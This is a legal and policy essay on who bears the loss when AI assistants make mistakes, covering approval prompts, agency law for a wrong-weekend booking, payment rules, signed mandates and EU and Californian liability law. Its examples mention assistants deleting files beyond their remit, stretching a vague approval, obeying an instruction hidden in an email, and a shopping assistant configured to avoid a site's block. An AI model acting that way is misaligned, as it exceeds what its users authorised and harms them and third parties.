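Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little real control. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

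One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators made serious mistakes while misinformed about what they most needed to know, which was whether the valve was open.

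An approval prompt can leave a user blamed for a mistake they were unlikely to catch. Suppose a developer approves 50 routine commands and then approves one that wipes a customer's files. The log records the developer's click and its time, but not that only about one tester in 20 stopped a dangerous command at that stage of a session. If the vendor uses the log to put all the blame on the developer, the prompt has protected the vendor more than the customer's files.

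Some users who get the blame are not crumple zones, though, because Elish's idea applies where control was limited and they had plenty. A person who switches off the prompts, connects the company's only copy of its accounts and leaves the assistant unattended has made three free choices. Holding users to their approvals also gives them more reason to read the prompts, and gives vendors more reason to offer a choice. If vendors stopped offering that choice, users would lose a power that many of them want, judging by how few would let an assistant book travel without asking.

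### Approvals that carry weight

The best defense of approval is that people already make binding decisions on small screens every day. Someone paying by phone sees the shop's name and a total, then touches a fingerprint sensor. Few people would accept "I wasn't really looking" as a reason to cancel that payment.

All four premises hold fairly well for this kind of approval. Buyers need no expertise to understand a total in dollars. The screen shows one decision, and a buyer who declines loses only the purchase. The fingerprint check also requires a deliberate movement, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking "OK" after dozens of other prompts that day.

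Software can also tie the approval to the action. Under EU rules for online payments, the payer must be shown the amount and the payee, and the resulting approval code works only for that amount and payee. An approval to "clean up the PR" has no such tie, so an assistant can stretch it to cover something the user never considered.

Even so, a fingerprint shows only that the right person was probably present, not that they read the screen. A clear total also doesn't help the user check facts that the screen leaves out. If an assistant picks a flight on the wrong day, the price may still be exactly what the user expected. A user who approves "$600, Northern Air" has accepted the price and the airline, but hasn't knowingly accepted the date.

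Approving a plan instead of each step also has some merit, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. But in the experiment by He and colleagues, most people trusted a well-written plan that was bound to fail.

### When approval should count

An approval should count heavily against the user when these conditions hold:

- The screen showed the facts that could have changed the answer, such as the recipient, the total, the date and whether anyone could undo the action, in words this user would understand.
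- The software then did exactly what the screen showed, and would have asked again if anything had changed.
- The user could say no without losing the rest of the job.
- Prompts came rarely enough for the user to read them, and the vendor had tested whether people notice a bad one.

A vendor can test the last condition much as Anthropic did, by recruiting people and showing them a bad request that can't take effect. If only one person in 20 stops it, approval isn't protecting the vendor's customers, and the vendor needs another safeguard.

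When the conditions do hold, the user is responsible for the decision to go ahead. The vendor can still be responsible if the assistant proposed the wrong flight, and the user's consent can't waive the rights of anyone else the action harms.

Suppose the approval screen in the television refund case showed the store and the $300 but left out the television's model number. The user who pressed "approve" is responsible for deciding to make a claim. The vendor is mostly responsible for the claim listing the wrong television, because the user had no way to see the mistake and the vendor could have prevented it by adding one line to the screen.

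## Authority: when the assistant's act binds the user, and who bears an unwanted purchase

When an assistant buys something, the seller can often hold the user to the purchase even if the assistant chose badly. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book a family holiday for up to $5,000, and it books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. Wagman (2026) uses a similar example in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* to describe a failure in which the user authorised every payment and every seller delivered what the assistant ordered, but the trip is nothing like what the user wanted.

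Suppose the user wrote "the last weekend in May" and the assistant booked the trip for the weekend before. The flights cost $3,000, and the hotel and hire car cost $2,000. The user notices the mistake ten days later, too late to cancel the flights under the 24-hour rule. The hotel and the car company both allow free cancellation, so the loss is $3,000.

The airline can keep that money if it has a binding contract with the user. Even then, the user might recover the loss from someone else, such as the vendor or the card company.

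### Authority when the agent is a person

If a human travel agent had booked the wrong weekend, agency law would largely settle whether the booking bound the customer and who had to pay for it. Under agency law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects agency law to be one of the most important frameworks for AI assistants too.

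Actual authority is what the principal has told the agent it may do, expressly or by implication. A user who has let a travel agent choose seats for years has implicitly authorised it to choose them again. The travel agent in this example had no actual authority to book the earlier weekend, because the user had named a different one.

Apparent authority can bind the principal anyway. It exists when something the principal said or did leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. If the user had told the airline that this travel agent handles all the family's bookings, the airline could reasonably accept a booking for any weekend. The agent's own assurances aren't enough, since otherwise anyone could gain authority by claiming it.

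A principal can also accept an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the user finds out about the mistake and takes the trip on the earlier weekend anyway, they can't refuse to pay for the flights.

A human agent who makes a mistake often ends up paying for it. If the agent had apparent authority, the user must pay the airline but can usually claim the $3,000 from the agent for ignoring the instruction. If the agent had neither kind of authority, the user owes the airline nothing, but the airline can usually claim against the agent, who implicitly promised that they had authority.

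### Why an AI assistant is not a legal agent

An AI assistant is not an agent in the legal sense, even if its vendor calls it one. It can't legally agree to act for anyone, and nobody can collect money from it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to ask which person or company authorised the assistant's conduct.

If the assistant is treated as a tool, the user has no agent to seek compensation from. The vendor is the obvious replacement, because a company can be an agent even if its software can't. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that the company acted as an agent of the employers using its software.

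If a court applied the Workday ruling's reasoning to a shopping assistant and treated its vendor as the user's agent, the vendor would normally have a duty to follow the user's instructions and act loyally. But the ruling concerned hiring and only allowed the claims to go ahead, so it gives weak support to a user whose assistant booked a holiday badly.

### Laws that attribute the assistant's acts to the user

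The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, addressed automated contracts long before today's AI assistants. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. The drafters explained that such a program binds the person using it, even if nobody reviewed the transaction. Two such programs can also form a contract with each other.

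The drafters reasoned that an electronic agent is a tool with no will of its own, so whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. They had fairly simple programs in mind, such as a car maker's computer that orders parts within limits the company has set. They also foresaw that AI might one day let programs learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves, and they left courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

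For the holiday, the Act suggests that the contract is binding, since the user employed the assistant to book flights and it booked some. But the Act leaves the question of whose act a booking was to other law. The user's best argument may be that only the assistant saw the notice that the fare was non-refundable. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz consider it unsettled whether a consumer has received notice of terms that their assistant accepted.

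The Act also lets an individual cancel the effect of a mistake made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have used it or benefited from it. Sellers can't remove this protection in their terms, as the Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error* confirms for that state.

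This rule would help a user who typed the wrong date into an airline's own booking assistant and got a ticket without seeing a confirmation screen. It fits the holiday booking badly because the user's own assistant made the error, and it is doubtful that this counts as an error "made by the individual". The airline's website probably showed a page for checking the dates, but only to the assistant. It is unsettled whether showing a page to a customer's software gives the customer a chance to correct a mistake.

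If the error rule doesn't apply, the ordinary law of mistake does. US courts seldom let one side cancel a contract over its own mistake unless the other side had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. An airline, for example, has no reason to suspect that a family wanted a different weekend.

Other countries can draw on the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template from the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL) that has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL explained in a working paper that it drafted the model law partly because an autonomous AI system's actions can be difficult to trace to the will of a particular party.

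Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated system's action was. Without such an agreement, UNCITRAL attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this. The holiday booking would therefore count as the user's act, even though the vendor runs the software.

Under Article 8, the other party can't rely on an act that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. An airline that sold 40 seats to a family of four would have trouble keeping the money, but it would have no way to tell that a booking was for the wrong weekend.

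The European Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and academics, published model rules on digital assistants for consumers in 2025. They also start by attributing the assistant's acts to the consumer, but they give the assistant's vendor duties to the consumer, such as letting the consumer set the criteria the assistant follows and disclosing conflicts of interest. These duties could help a holiday user because they apply to the vendor, whereas the American and UN texts mainly settle matters between buyer and seller. However, the rules are proposals that no country has to adopt.

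### When the assistant belongs to the business

Businesses also have to answer for what their software does. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that travellers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied afterwards, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow this.

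In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected that argument and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

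Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz conclude that companies won't be able to disclaim responsibility for AI tools they choose to deploy. They may be right, but *Moffatt* only weakly supports this. The tribunal that decided it handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts, even in British Columbia. It found that Air Canada had carelessly given false information, not that the chatbot had made a contract. The chatbot could only answer questions, and Air Canada could have tested its answers. The decision therefore offers little guidance on whether consumers must pay for what their own assistants buy.

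### The website's permission

An assistant also needs access to the seller's website, and the user's permission may not be enough. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's launch that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store. Perplexity chose not to have Comet send a signal that would have identified the assistant and let Amazon block it.

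Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. The court found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

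The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order on 4 August. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) noted that the federal law punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorisation, and called the assistant "a tool, not a person". On the evidence so far, it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. Perplexity's servers had never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

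Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

The ruling did not make the user's permission count as Amazon's. Smith pointed out that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms apply to the shopper, who could lose their account for using a banned assistant. The same problem could arise when an assistant books the holiday. United Airlines announced in November that it would block assistants from booking tickets, and Steele reports that the restriction also covers access through travel agencies and fare-comparison sites.

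Perplexity argued that any intent behind the assistant's acts belonged to the user. If courts accepted that argument in every kind of case, a vendor could avoid responsibility for almost anything its assistant did. But Smith limited the ruling to access under these two laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort claims, in which people seek compensation for wrongful harm.

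### Stolen, mistaken and unwanted purchases

Payment law sometimes returns a buyer's money even if the contract with the seller is valid. How much it helps depends on what went wrong:

- An unauthorised purchase is one that somebody makes without the user's authority, such as a thief who books a flight with a stolen card.
- A mistaken purchase involves the wrong item or amount, as when the airline charges $30,000 for a $3,000 booking.
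- An authorised but unwanted purchase goes to the right seller for the agreed amount, and the seller delivers, but the assistant has misread the user's instruction. The holiday belongs here.

| | Unauthorised | Mistaken | Authorised but unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit cards | The user owes at most $50 | The card company must correct a seller's wrong charge if the user reports it within 60 days of the statement | No specific right to a refund |
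| US debit cards and bank transfers | The user usually owes at most $50 after a prompt report, and more after a late one | The bank must correct its own errors, but generally not the customer's | No specific right to a refund |
| EU payments | The user owes at most €50, barring fraud or gross negligence | The bank must correct its own errors and try to recover money that the user sent to a wrong account number | No general right to a refund |

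Under US credit card law, which borrows from agency law, a purchase is unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. If a cardholder lends a card to a friend for groceries and the friend buys a television, the cardholder may well have to pay. This makes it difficult for a user to argue that the booking for the wrong weekend was unauthorised on the grounds that they never gave the assistant authority to make it.

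The rules for US debit cards and bank transfers are even less favourable to the user. Under the official commentary, a customer who gives someone access to an account is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. These rules refer to people, so it is unsettled whether they apply to software. But comparing an assistant to a person doesn't help a user who connected their own account to it.

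Banks also appear to hold users responsible for purchases made by assistants they authorised to act. Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-verification company Nametag, describes this practice in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*. His company would benefit if shops checked identities more often, but his description is consistent with the rules for people.

In the EU, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. A user who approved a $3,000 payment to the airline gave that consent, even if the ticket was for the wrong date. Another EU rule comes closer to covering misread instructions. A payer who lets a seller collect money without fixing the amount can claim a refund within eight weeks if the charge is higher than they could reasonably have expected. That might help if an assistant agreed to an open-ended hotel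 bill, but not here, because the holiday stayed within its budget.

EU consumers can also return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. This lets them undo many authorised but unwanted purchases, such as a television in the wrong size, but not flights or hotel rooms for particular dates. American consumers have no general right to return what they buy online, so they depend more on each shop's policy.

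### Who pays when no rule decides

The user, the vendor, the seller or the payment company could bear the loss from a misread instruction, and Wagman finds no rule that determines which. Luke Gebb, who leads global innovation at American Express, similarly said in Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that an error by the AI agent, rather than by the shop or the cardholder, was a new situation that nobody had yet worked out how to handle.

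American Express has promised to cover some of these losses itself. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the main terms:

- The user must have a US card, and the assistant must be registered with American Express.
- The assistant must send American Express a record of what the user wanted to buy, which the user has confirmed.
- The purchase must differ from that record.
- The user must first try to return the purchase, where that is possible.

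A successful claim would cover the full price and other reasonable costs. A booking for the wrong weekend should qualify if the record included the date. American Express may reject claims based on subjective wishes, such as a request for the "best" or a "really nice" hotel. In Wagman's version of the holiday, the hotel is also 40 minutes from the beach. The user could probably claim for that only if the record set a maximum distance.

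American Express says it will offer this cover in the future, and it can change the terms at any time. Kiplinger's November guide nevertheless lists American Express as the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. A user relying on that protection should check that the cover has started and that their assistant is registered.

### How ChatGPT Wallet handles a purchase

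ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, protects well against theft but less well against misread instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, describes how a purchase works:

1. The user adds a card to the wallet once.
2. When a dot is ready to buy something, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card.
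3. The user approves the purchase with a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint.
4. The card network creates a token, a stand-in for the real card that has a different number, security code and expiry date.
5. The seller charges the token, and the charge appears on the user's real card.

The token hides the real card number from both the dot and the seller, so a thief who breaks into the seller's records can't steal it there. The security check makes it harder for someone who has picked up the user's phone to approve a purchase, but neither measure helps if the dot has chosen the wrong weekend.

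The review could catch that mistake if the screen shows the travel dates and the user reads them. But a user who approves the wrong dates will find it harder to argue that they never authorised the booking. According to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (Constantin, 2026), each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the dot to buy. That record would support a user whose dot bought something different from what the screen showed, but it would support the airline if the screen showed 22 May.

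OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises that users keep their card's existing protections for "eligible disputes". Constantin gives a defective item as an example. An unwanted ticket for a flight that leaves on time is not defective, so the user would have to rely on the airline's goodwill. Sellers also keep control of returns and customer service.

OpenAI expects to let users skip the review of individual purchases. Steele reports that it eventually wants them to approve purchases in advance by setting limits on spending, categories or time periods. Wagman welcomes this, arguing that an assistant that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. But skipping the review would also remove the step most likely to catch the booking for the wrong weekend, which a $5,000 limit on travel in May would have allowed.

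### What a signed mandate can prove

If nobody reviews the purchase, a record of the user's instruction becomes more important. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard for purchases by AI assistants, creates this record with signed mandates. In the version Google announced in September 2025, an "intent mandate" records what the user wants, including conditions such as a price limit, and a "cart mandate" records the exact items and price. A user who is present signs the cart mandate before the assistant pays. A user who won't be present signs the intent mandate in advance, and the assistant can then buy something that meets the conditions.

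The user's device computes the signature from the text of the mandate and a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that secret key for exactly this text. If someone later changes "29 May" to "22 May", the check fails. A thief who doesn't have the secret key can't produce a valid mandate, and neither the user nor the seller can easily lie about what the mandate contained.

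Suppose the user's mandate allowed travel only from 28 to 31 May. Software at the airline or card network could compare the flight dates with the mandate and refuse any booking outside those dates. Receiving the mandate could also weaken the airline's legal position. Apparent authority requires the seller to have reasonably believed that the assistant had authority, and an airline that had received the permitted dates would struggle to show that. Today the seller usually can't see the user's instruction, which is one reason the loss stays with the user.

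A vague mandate would not have the same effect. If it allowed "a beach weekend in May for up to $5,000", a booking for the wrong weekend would pass every check. The signature would prove that the user had agreed to those words, but not that the assistant had interpreted them sensibly, compared several hotels or ignored a hotel owner's offer to pay for bookings. Wagman likewise distinguishes authorization to spend from authorization to judge.

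Wagman therefore wants mandates to include the user's priorities and the situations in which the assistant must ask. One suggested condition, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", would have saved the $3,000, and software can check it fairly easily. A wish for a relaxing hotel is much harder to check. Detailed mandates also take time to write, and people delegate partly to save time.

Sharing a mandate with the seller can cost the user money too. An airline that knows a family will pay up to $5,000 has less reason to offer the trip for $4,000. Wagman recognises the privacy problem and wants sellers and payment companies to be able to verify the relevant limits while seeing only as much of the user's instructions as necessary.

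### Should the user bear the loss?

The case for making the user pay for an unwanted purchase is that the user chose the task, set the budget and would have benefited if the booking had gone well. It is fair to ask someone who saves an evening of comparing flights to accept some risk in return. The user also knows things that nobody else does, such as which weekend the children are free, and having to pay for misunderstandings gives users a reason to write clear instructions.

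The airline, meanwhile, honored the booking and held seats it could have sold to someone else. If users could cancel any purchase by claiming that their assistant had misunderstood, they could book flights for three weekends and later cancel two of them for free. Airlines would probably respond by raising fares or banning assistants, which would hurt honest users.

These are good reasons to let the airline keep the $3,000, but most of them don't apply to the vendor. The vendor benefits from the task, usually through a subscription, and it supplied the software that misread the date. A human travel agent who ignored a clear instruction couldn't usually keep the fee and leave the customer with the whole loss. The user can't make a similar claim against the assistant, so the argument from agency law gives some support to a claim against the vendor.

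The comparison with a tool has also weakened since 1999. The car maker in the drafters' example set the limits for ordering parts and could predict what its computer would do. A user can choose the words "the last weekend in May", but can't inspect or correct how a model interprets them. The user therefore has less control than a driver, who can expect a car to turn the way they steer. That difference weakens a possible defense of the tool rule, that drivers are responsible for where they drive even though few understand their engines.

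Making vendors pay for unwanted purchases would have drawbacks for users too. If assistants misread one holiday request in 200 and each mistake cost $3,000, full compensation would cost vendors an average of $15 per booking. Vendors might raise prices or make their assistants ask more questions. Some users might prefer a cheaper assistant and accept the risk.

Suppose an assistant spends $3,000 on non-refundable flights for 22 May when the user wanted to travel on the last weekend of the month. How the user and the vendor should share the loss depends largely on the instruction. A user who wrote "the last weekend in May" gave a clear instruction, so the vendor should bear most of the loss if nobody showed them the dates before payment. If that user approved a screen that clearly showed 22 May, they should bear a good part of it. If the user wrote only "a weekend in May", the assistant stayed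 within its authority and the loss is mainly theirs, though the vendor could have designed the assistant to ask which weekend they meant before paying.

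## Fault and defect: what the law asks of users and vendors

If an assistant deletes a user's family photographs, there is no unwanted contract to dispute, as there would be if it had booked the wrong weekend, so the user needs another basis for compensation. The two main ones are negligence, which requires proof that someone's carelessness caused the harm, and product liability, which requires proof that a defect caused it. Under product liability, a manufacturer may have to pay even if it took all reasonable care.

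### Negligence

An injured person generally has to prove four things to win a negligence claim:

- **Duty:** the other party had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them.
- **Breach:** that party did less than a reasonably careful person or company would have done.
- **Causation:** the harm would not have happened without the breach, and harm of that kind was foreseeable.
- **Loss:** the injured person suffered a kind of loss for which courts award money.

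Breach is hard to judge because nobody has settled what reasonable care means for an AI assistant. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects US courts to look at how a company chose its vendor, tested the assistant, monitored it and responded to incidents. It also expects the standard to change quickly, so running a fairly autonomous assistant with little oversight could seem reasonable today and negligent in a few years. Published research may speed up that change. After Anthropic's experiment with testers, for example, a vendor will find it harder to argue that an approval prompt was enough protection.

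Users can be negligent too. Suppose a user knows that their assistant has twice emptied the wrong folder, but still connects it to a drive they share with their brother. If the assistant deletes the brother's thesis, he has a claim against the user, who ignored a known danger. His claim would be much weaker if this were the assistant's first mistake.

In negligence cases, courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss unless the parties had a special relationship, such as adviser and client. They have also disagreed about whether deleting data damages property or causes only financial loss.

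### Product liability

In a product liability claim, the injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Liability is strict, so the injured person doesn't have to show carelessness, but showing a loss isn't enough. If a user tells an assistant to delete a folder and regrets it the next day, the assistant has caused a loss, but that doesn't make it defective.

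The difference from negligence is smaller in the United States, where many claims concern a product's design. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expect plaintiffs to argue that an assistant's design was defective because, for example, it didn't require human approval for high-stakes actions. Courts would then probably ask whether a safer design was feasible and whether the developer adequately considered the risks, which is close to asking whether the developer was careful. Plaintiffs may also argue that a vendor failed to warn them of a known limitation.

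| | What would make them liable in negligence | What would make them liable for a defect |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ignoring a danger that a careful person would have noticed | Normally nothing, because the user didn't supply the product |
| Deployer | Choosing, setting up or monitoring the assistant carelessly | Usually nothing, unless it supplies the assistant under its own name or after substantially modifying it |
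| Vendor | Designing or testing carelessly, or leaving a known flaw in place | Supplying an assistant that is less safe than people are entitled to expect |

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that companies first place on the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December".

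The Directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or the vendor's servers. The manufacturer is the company that develops the software or sells it under its own name. A vendor that puts its brand on an assistant built around another company's model is therefore a manufacturer. If the model is defective, its developer can also be liable, as the maker of a component. The injured person can then claim full compensation from either company.

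The Directive covers an assistant that is free to use, as long as a company supplies it commercially. But it excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Someone who downloads an assistant from a volunteer project may have no manufacturer to claim from, whereas a company that builds the same code into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

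An assistant already on the EU market before 9 December stays under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a later modification or update may bring it under the new ones. Unless product-safety rules set another test, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and must also create a new hazard or increase the risk. A vendor that swaps its assistant's model every few months could argue that it foresaw such changes, and courts will have to decide when to accept that argument.

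### Which harms count

Only people can claim under the Directive, not companies. They can claim for three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work

The Directive covers property used for both private and professional purposes, such as a laptop, but not data used for both, because European Union lawmakers feared too many lawsuits. A company in SaaStr's position, whose business database Replit's assistant deleted, would therefore have no claim under the Directive. A person who can restore private files from a backup for free would usually have no claim either, because they have suffered no material loss.

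The Directive also excludes purely financial loss, meaning money lost without any injury, damaged property or destroyed data. It therefore doesn't cover the $3,000 flights for the wrong weekend or the $4,000 payment to a stranger's account. Privacy infringements don't qualify on their own, so the tenants whose bank statements went to the wrong people would have to rely on data-protection law.

One reason for excluding financial loss is that the Directive judges a product by its safety, not its fitness for use. A product that works badly without endangering anyone is mainly a matter for contract law. Another common argument is that financial losses can spread almost without limit. One faulty update could cost millions of users and the people they do business with a little money each, and a manufacturer would struggle to estimate that liability in advance.

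These reasons made more sense for products like kettles and cars than they do for assistants that can spend money. The most common violations in the airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues were wrong charges and refunds, and the Directive would not compensate a customer for those. It does cover financial losses that result from the types of damage it lists. If an assistant destroys a person's private tax records and an accountant charges €150 to reconstruct them, the person can include the €150 in the claim.

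### What makes an assistant defective

A court must ask what safety the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what the particular user hoped for. It considers all the circumstances, including how the vendor presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it, which other products it connects to and whether it can learn new behaviour after release.

A warning can't make an unsafe product safe. If an assistant wipes folders nobody mentioned, a line in the settings saying it may delete files would not excuse the vendor. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, and the Directive's example is a machine operator who loses concentration. A user who approves the fiftieth prompt of the day without reading it makes a similar lapse, so a vendor would have trouble calling it unforeseeable.

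A manufacturer also can't escape liability because its product behaved unexpectedly. According to the Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its rules, a company that builds a product able to start acting in ways nobody planned still has to answer for the harm this causes. This fits AI models well, since their developers can't predict everything the models will do.

A security weakness can also be a defect. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and the assistant follows it and deletes the user's private files. If the assistant was less secure than the public is entitled to expect, the vendor is liable to the user for the full loss, even though the attacker helped cause it. But the user can't prove a defect merely by showing that a rival's newer assistant would have ignored the instruction.

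### Proof, updates and defences

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That is difficult when the vendor holds the logs and nobody can fully explain the model's behaviour, so the Directive eases the task in several ways:

1. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor fails to do so, the court presumes a defect.
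2. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
3. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity, the injured person need only show that a defect or causal link is likely.

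The vendor can try to disprove any of these presumptions. The injured person can rely on the fourth without explaining how the AI system works, because requiring that explanation would defeat the presumption's purpose.

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it released the product. That defence is no longer available for software the manufacturer still controls. If an update in March introduces a deletion bug, the vendor can't defend itself by showing that the assistant worked well when the user signed up in January. The defence is also unavailable if the vendor fails to supply an update needed for safety. The Directive makes the manufacturer liable for harm that results from the missing update, though it doesn't require anyone to issue updates.

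A manufacturer can also escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge then accessible, so the manufacturer's own ignorance isn't enough. Researchers have widely documented assistants that delete the wrong files or obey planted instructions, so a vendor would find it hard to use this defence for either problem.

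A court may reduce or reject a claim if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. The Directive's example is someone who carelessly fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. That example is less relevant to an assistant that runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor installs the updates.

The injured person has three years to sue after they discover, or should have discovered, the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product reached the market.

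### Which countries have adopted the new rules

The Directive works through national laws, which all 27 EU countries must have in force by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, another 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress.

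Germany's parliament has since passed the law, on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses. The Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Austrian users may therefore have to rely for a while on the old law, under which it was disputed whether software was a product.

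National laws will also differ, although the Directive is meant to set one level of protection across the EU. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that Germany and at least eight other countries are keeping the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft doesn't include it. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden have proposed easing the burden of proof at a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties". A lower threshold would help injured people, but the Directive doesn't expressly allow countries to vary it, so a court may have to decide whether they can.

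### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is mainly meant to prevent harm. It sets separate duties for providers, which develop an AI system or have one developed and supply it under their own name, and for deployers, which use a system in their work. A private person who lets an assistant tidy their files at home is neither, so they have no duties under the Act.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for selecting job applicants. The provider must manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, document how it works, and build in logging and human oversight. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, and monitor how it performs. An assistant that sorts household mail would rarely be high-risk, but an employer that uses an assistant to rank applicants may well take on these duties.

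Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The high-risk rules have not yet taken effect, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, but regulators can already fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions or label AI-generated content properly.

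Those fines don't go to injured people, because the AI Act is not a compensation law. The Commission proposed a separate law in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. The AI Act can still help claimants indirectly, because a court can presume under the Product Liability Directive that a system is defective if it lacks logging that EU law requires for safety.

### California's AB 316

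In California lawsuits over harm from AI, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI can't argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) has barred this defence since 1 January 2026. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban narrow but targeted.

The law covers people who used the AI, so it can apply to an individual as well as a company. The user whose assistant deleted a brother's thesis couldn't defend against the claim by saying that the assistant had acted on its own. The brother would still have to prove that the user was careless, because AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new right to compensation.

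Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, according to AGORA's *California AB 316*, a summary in a database of AI laws. The California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis also restates the state's general rule that people are responsible for harm they cause through a lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person carelessly brought it on themselves.

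A vendor can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the assistant decided to delete the files, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, so the barred defence may partly survive. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) analysis recognised that developers and deployers can't foresee everything an autonomous system does, and that courts may struggle to apply traditional rules based on foreseeability and blame. Unlike the barred defence, the foreseeability argument needs evidence, and a vendor with similar complaints on file could not credibly make it.

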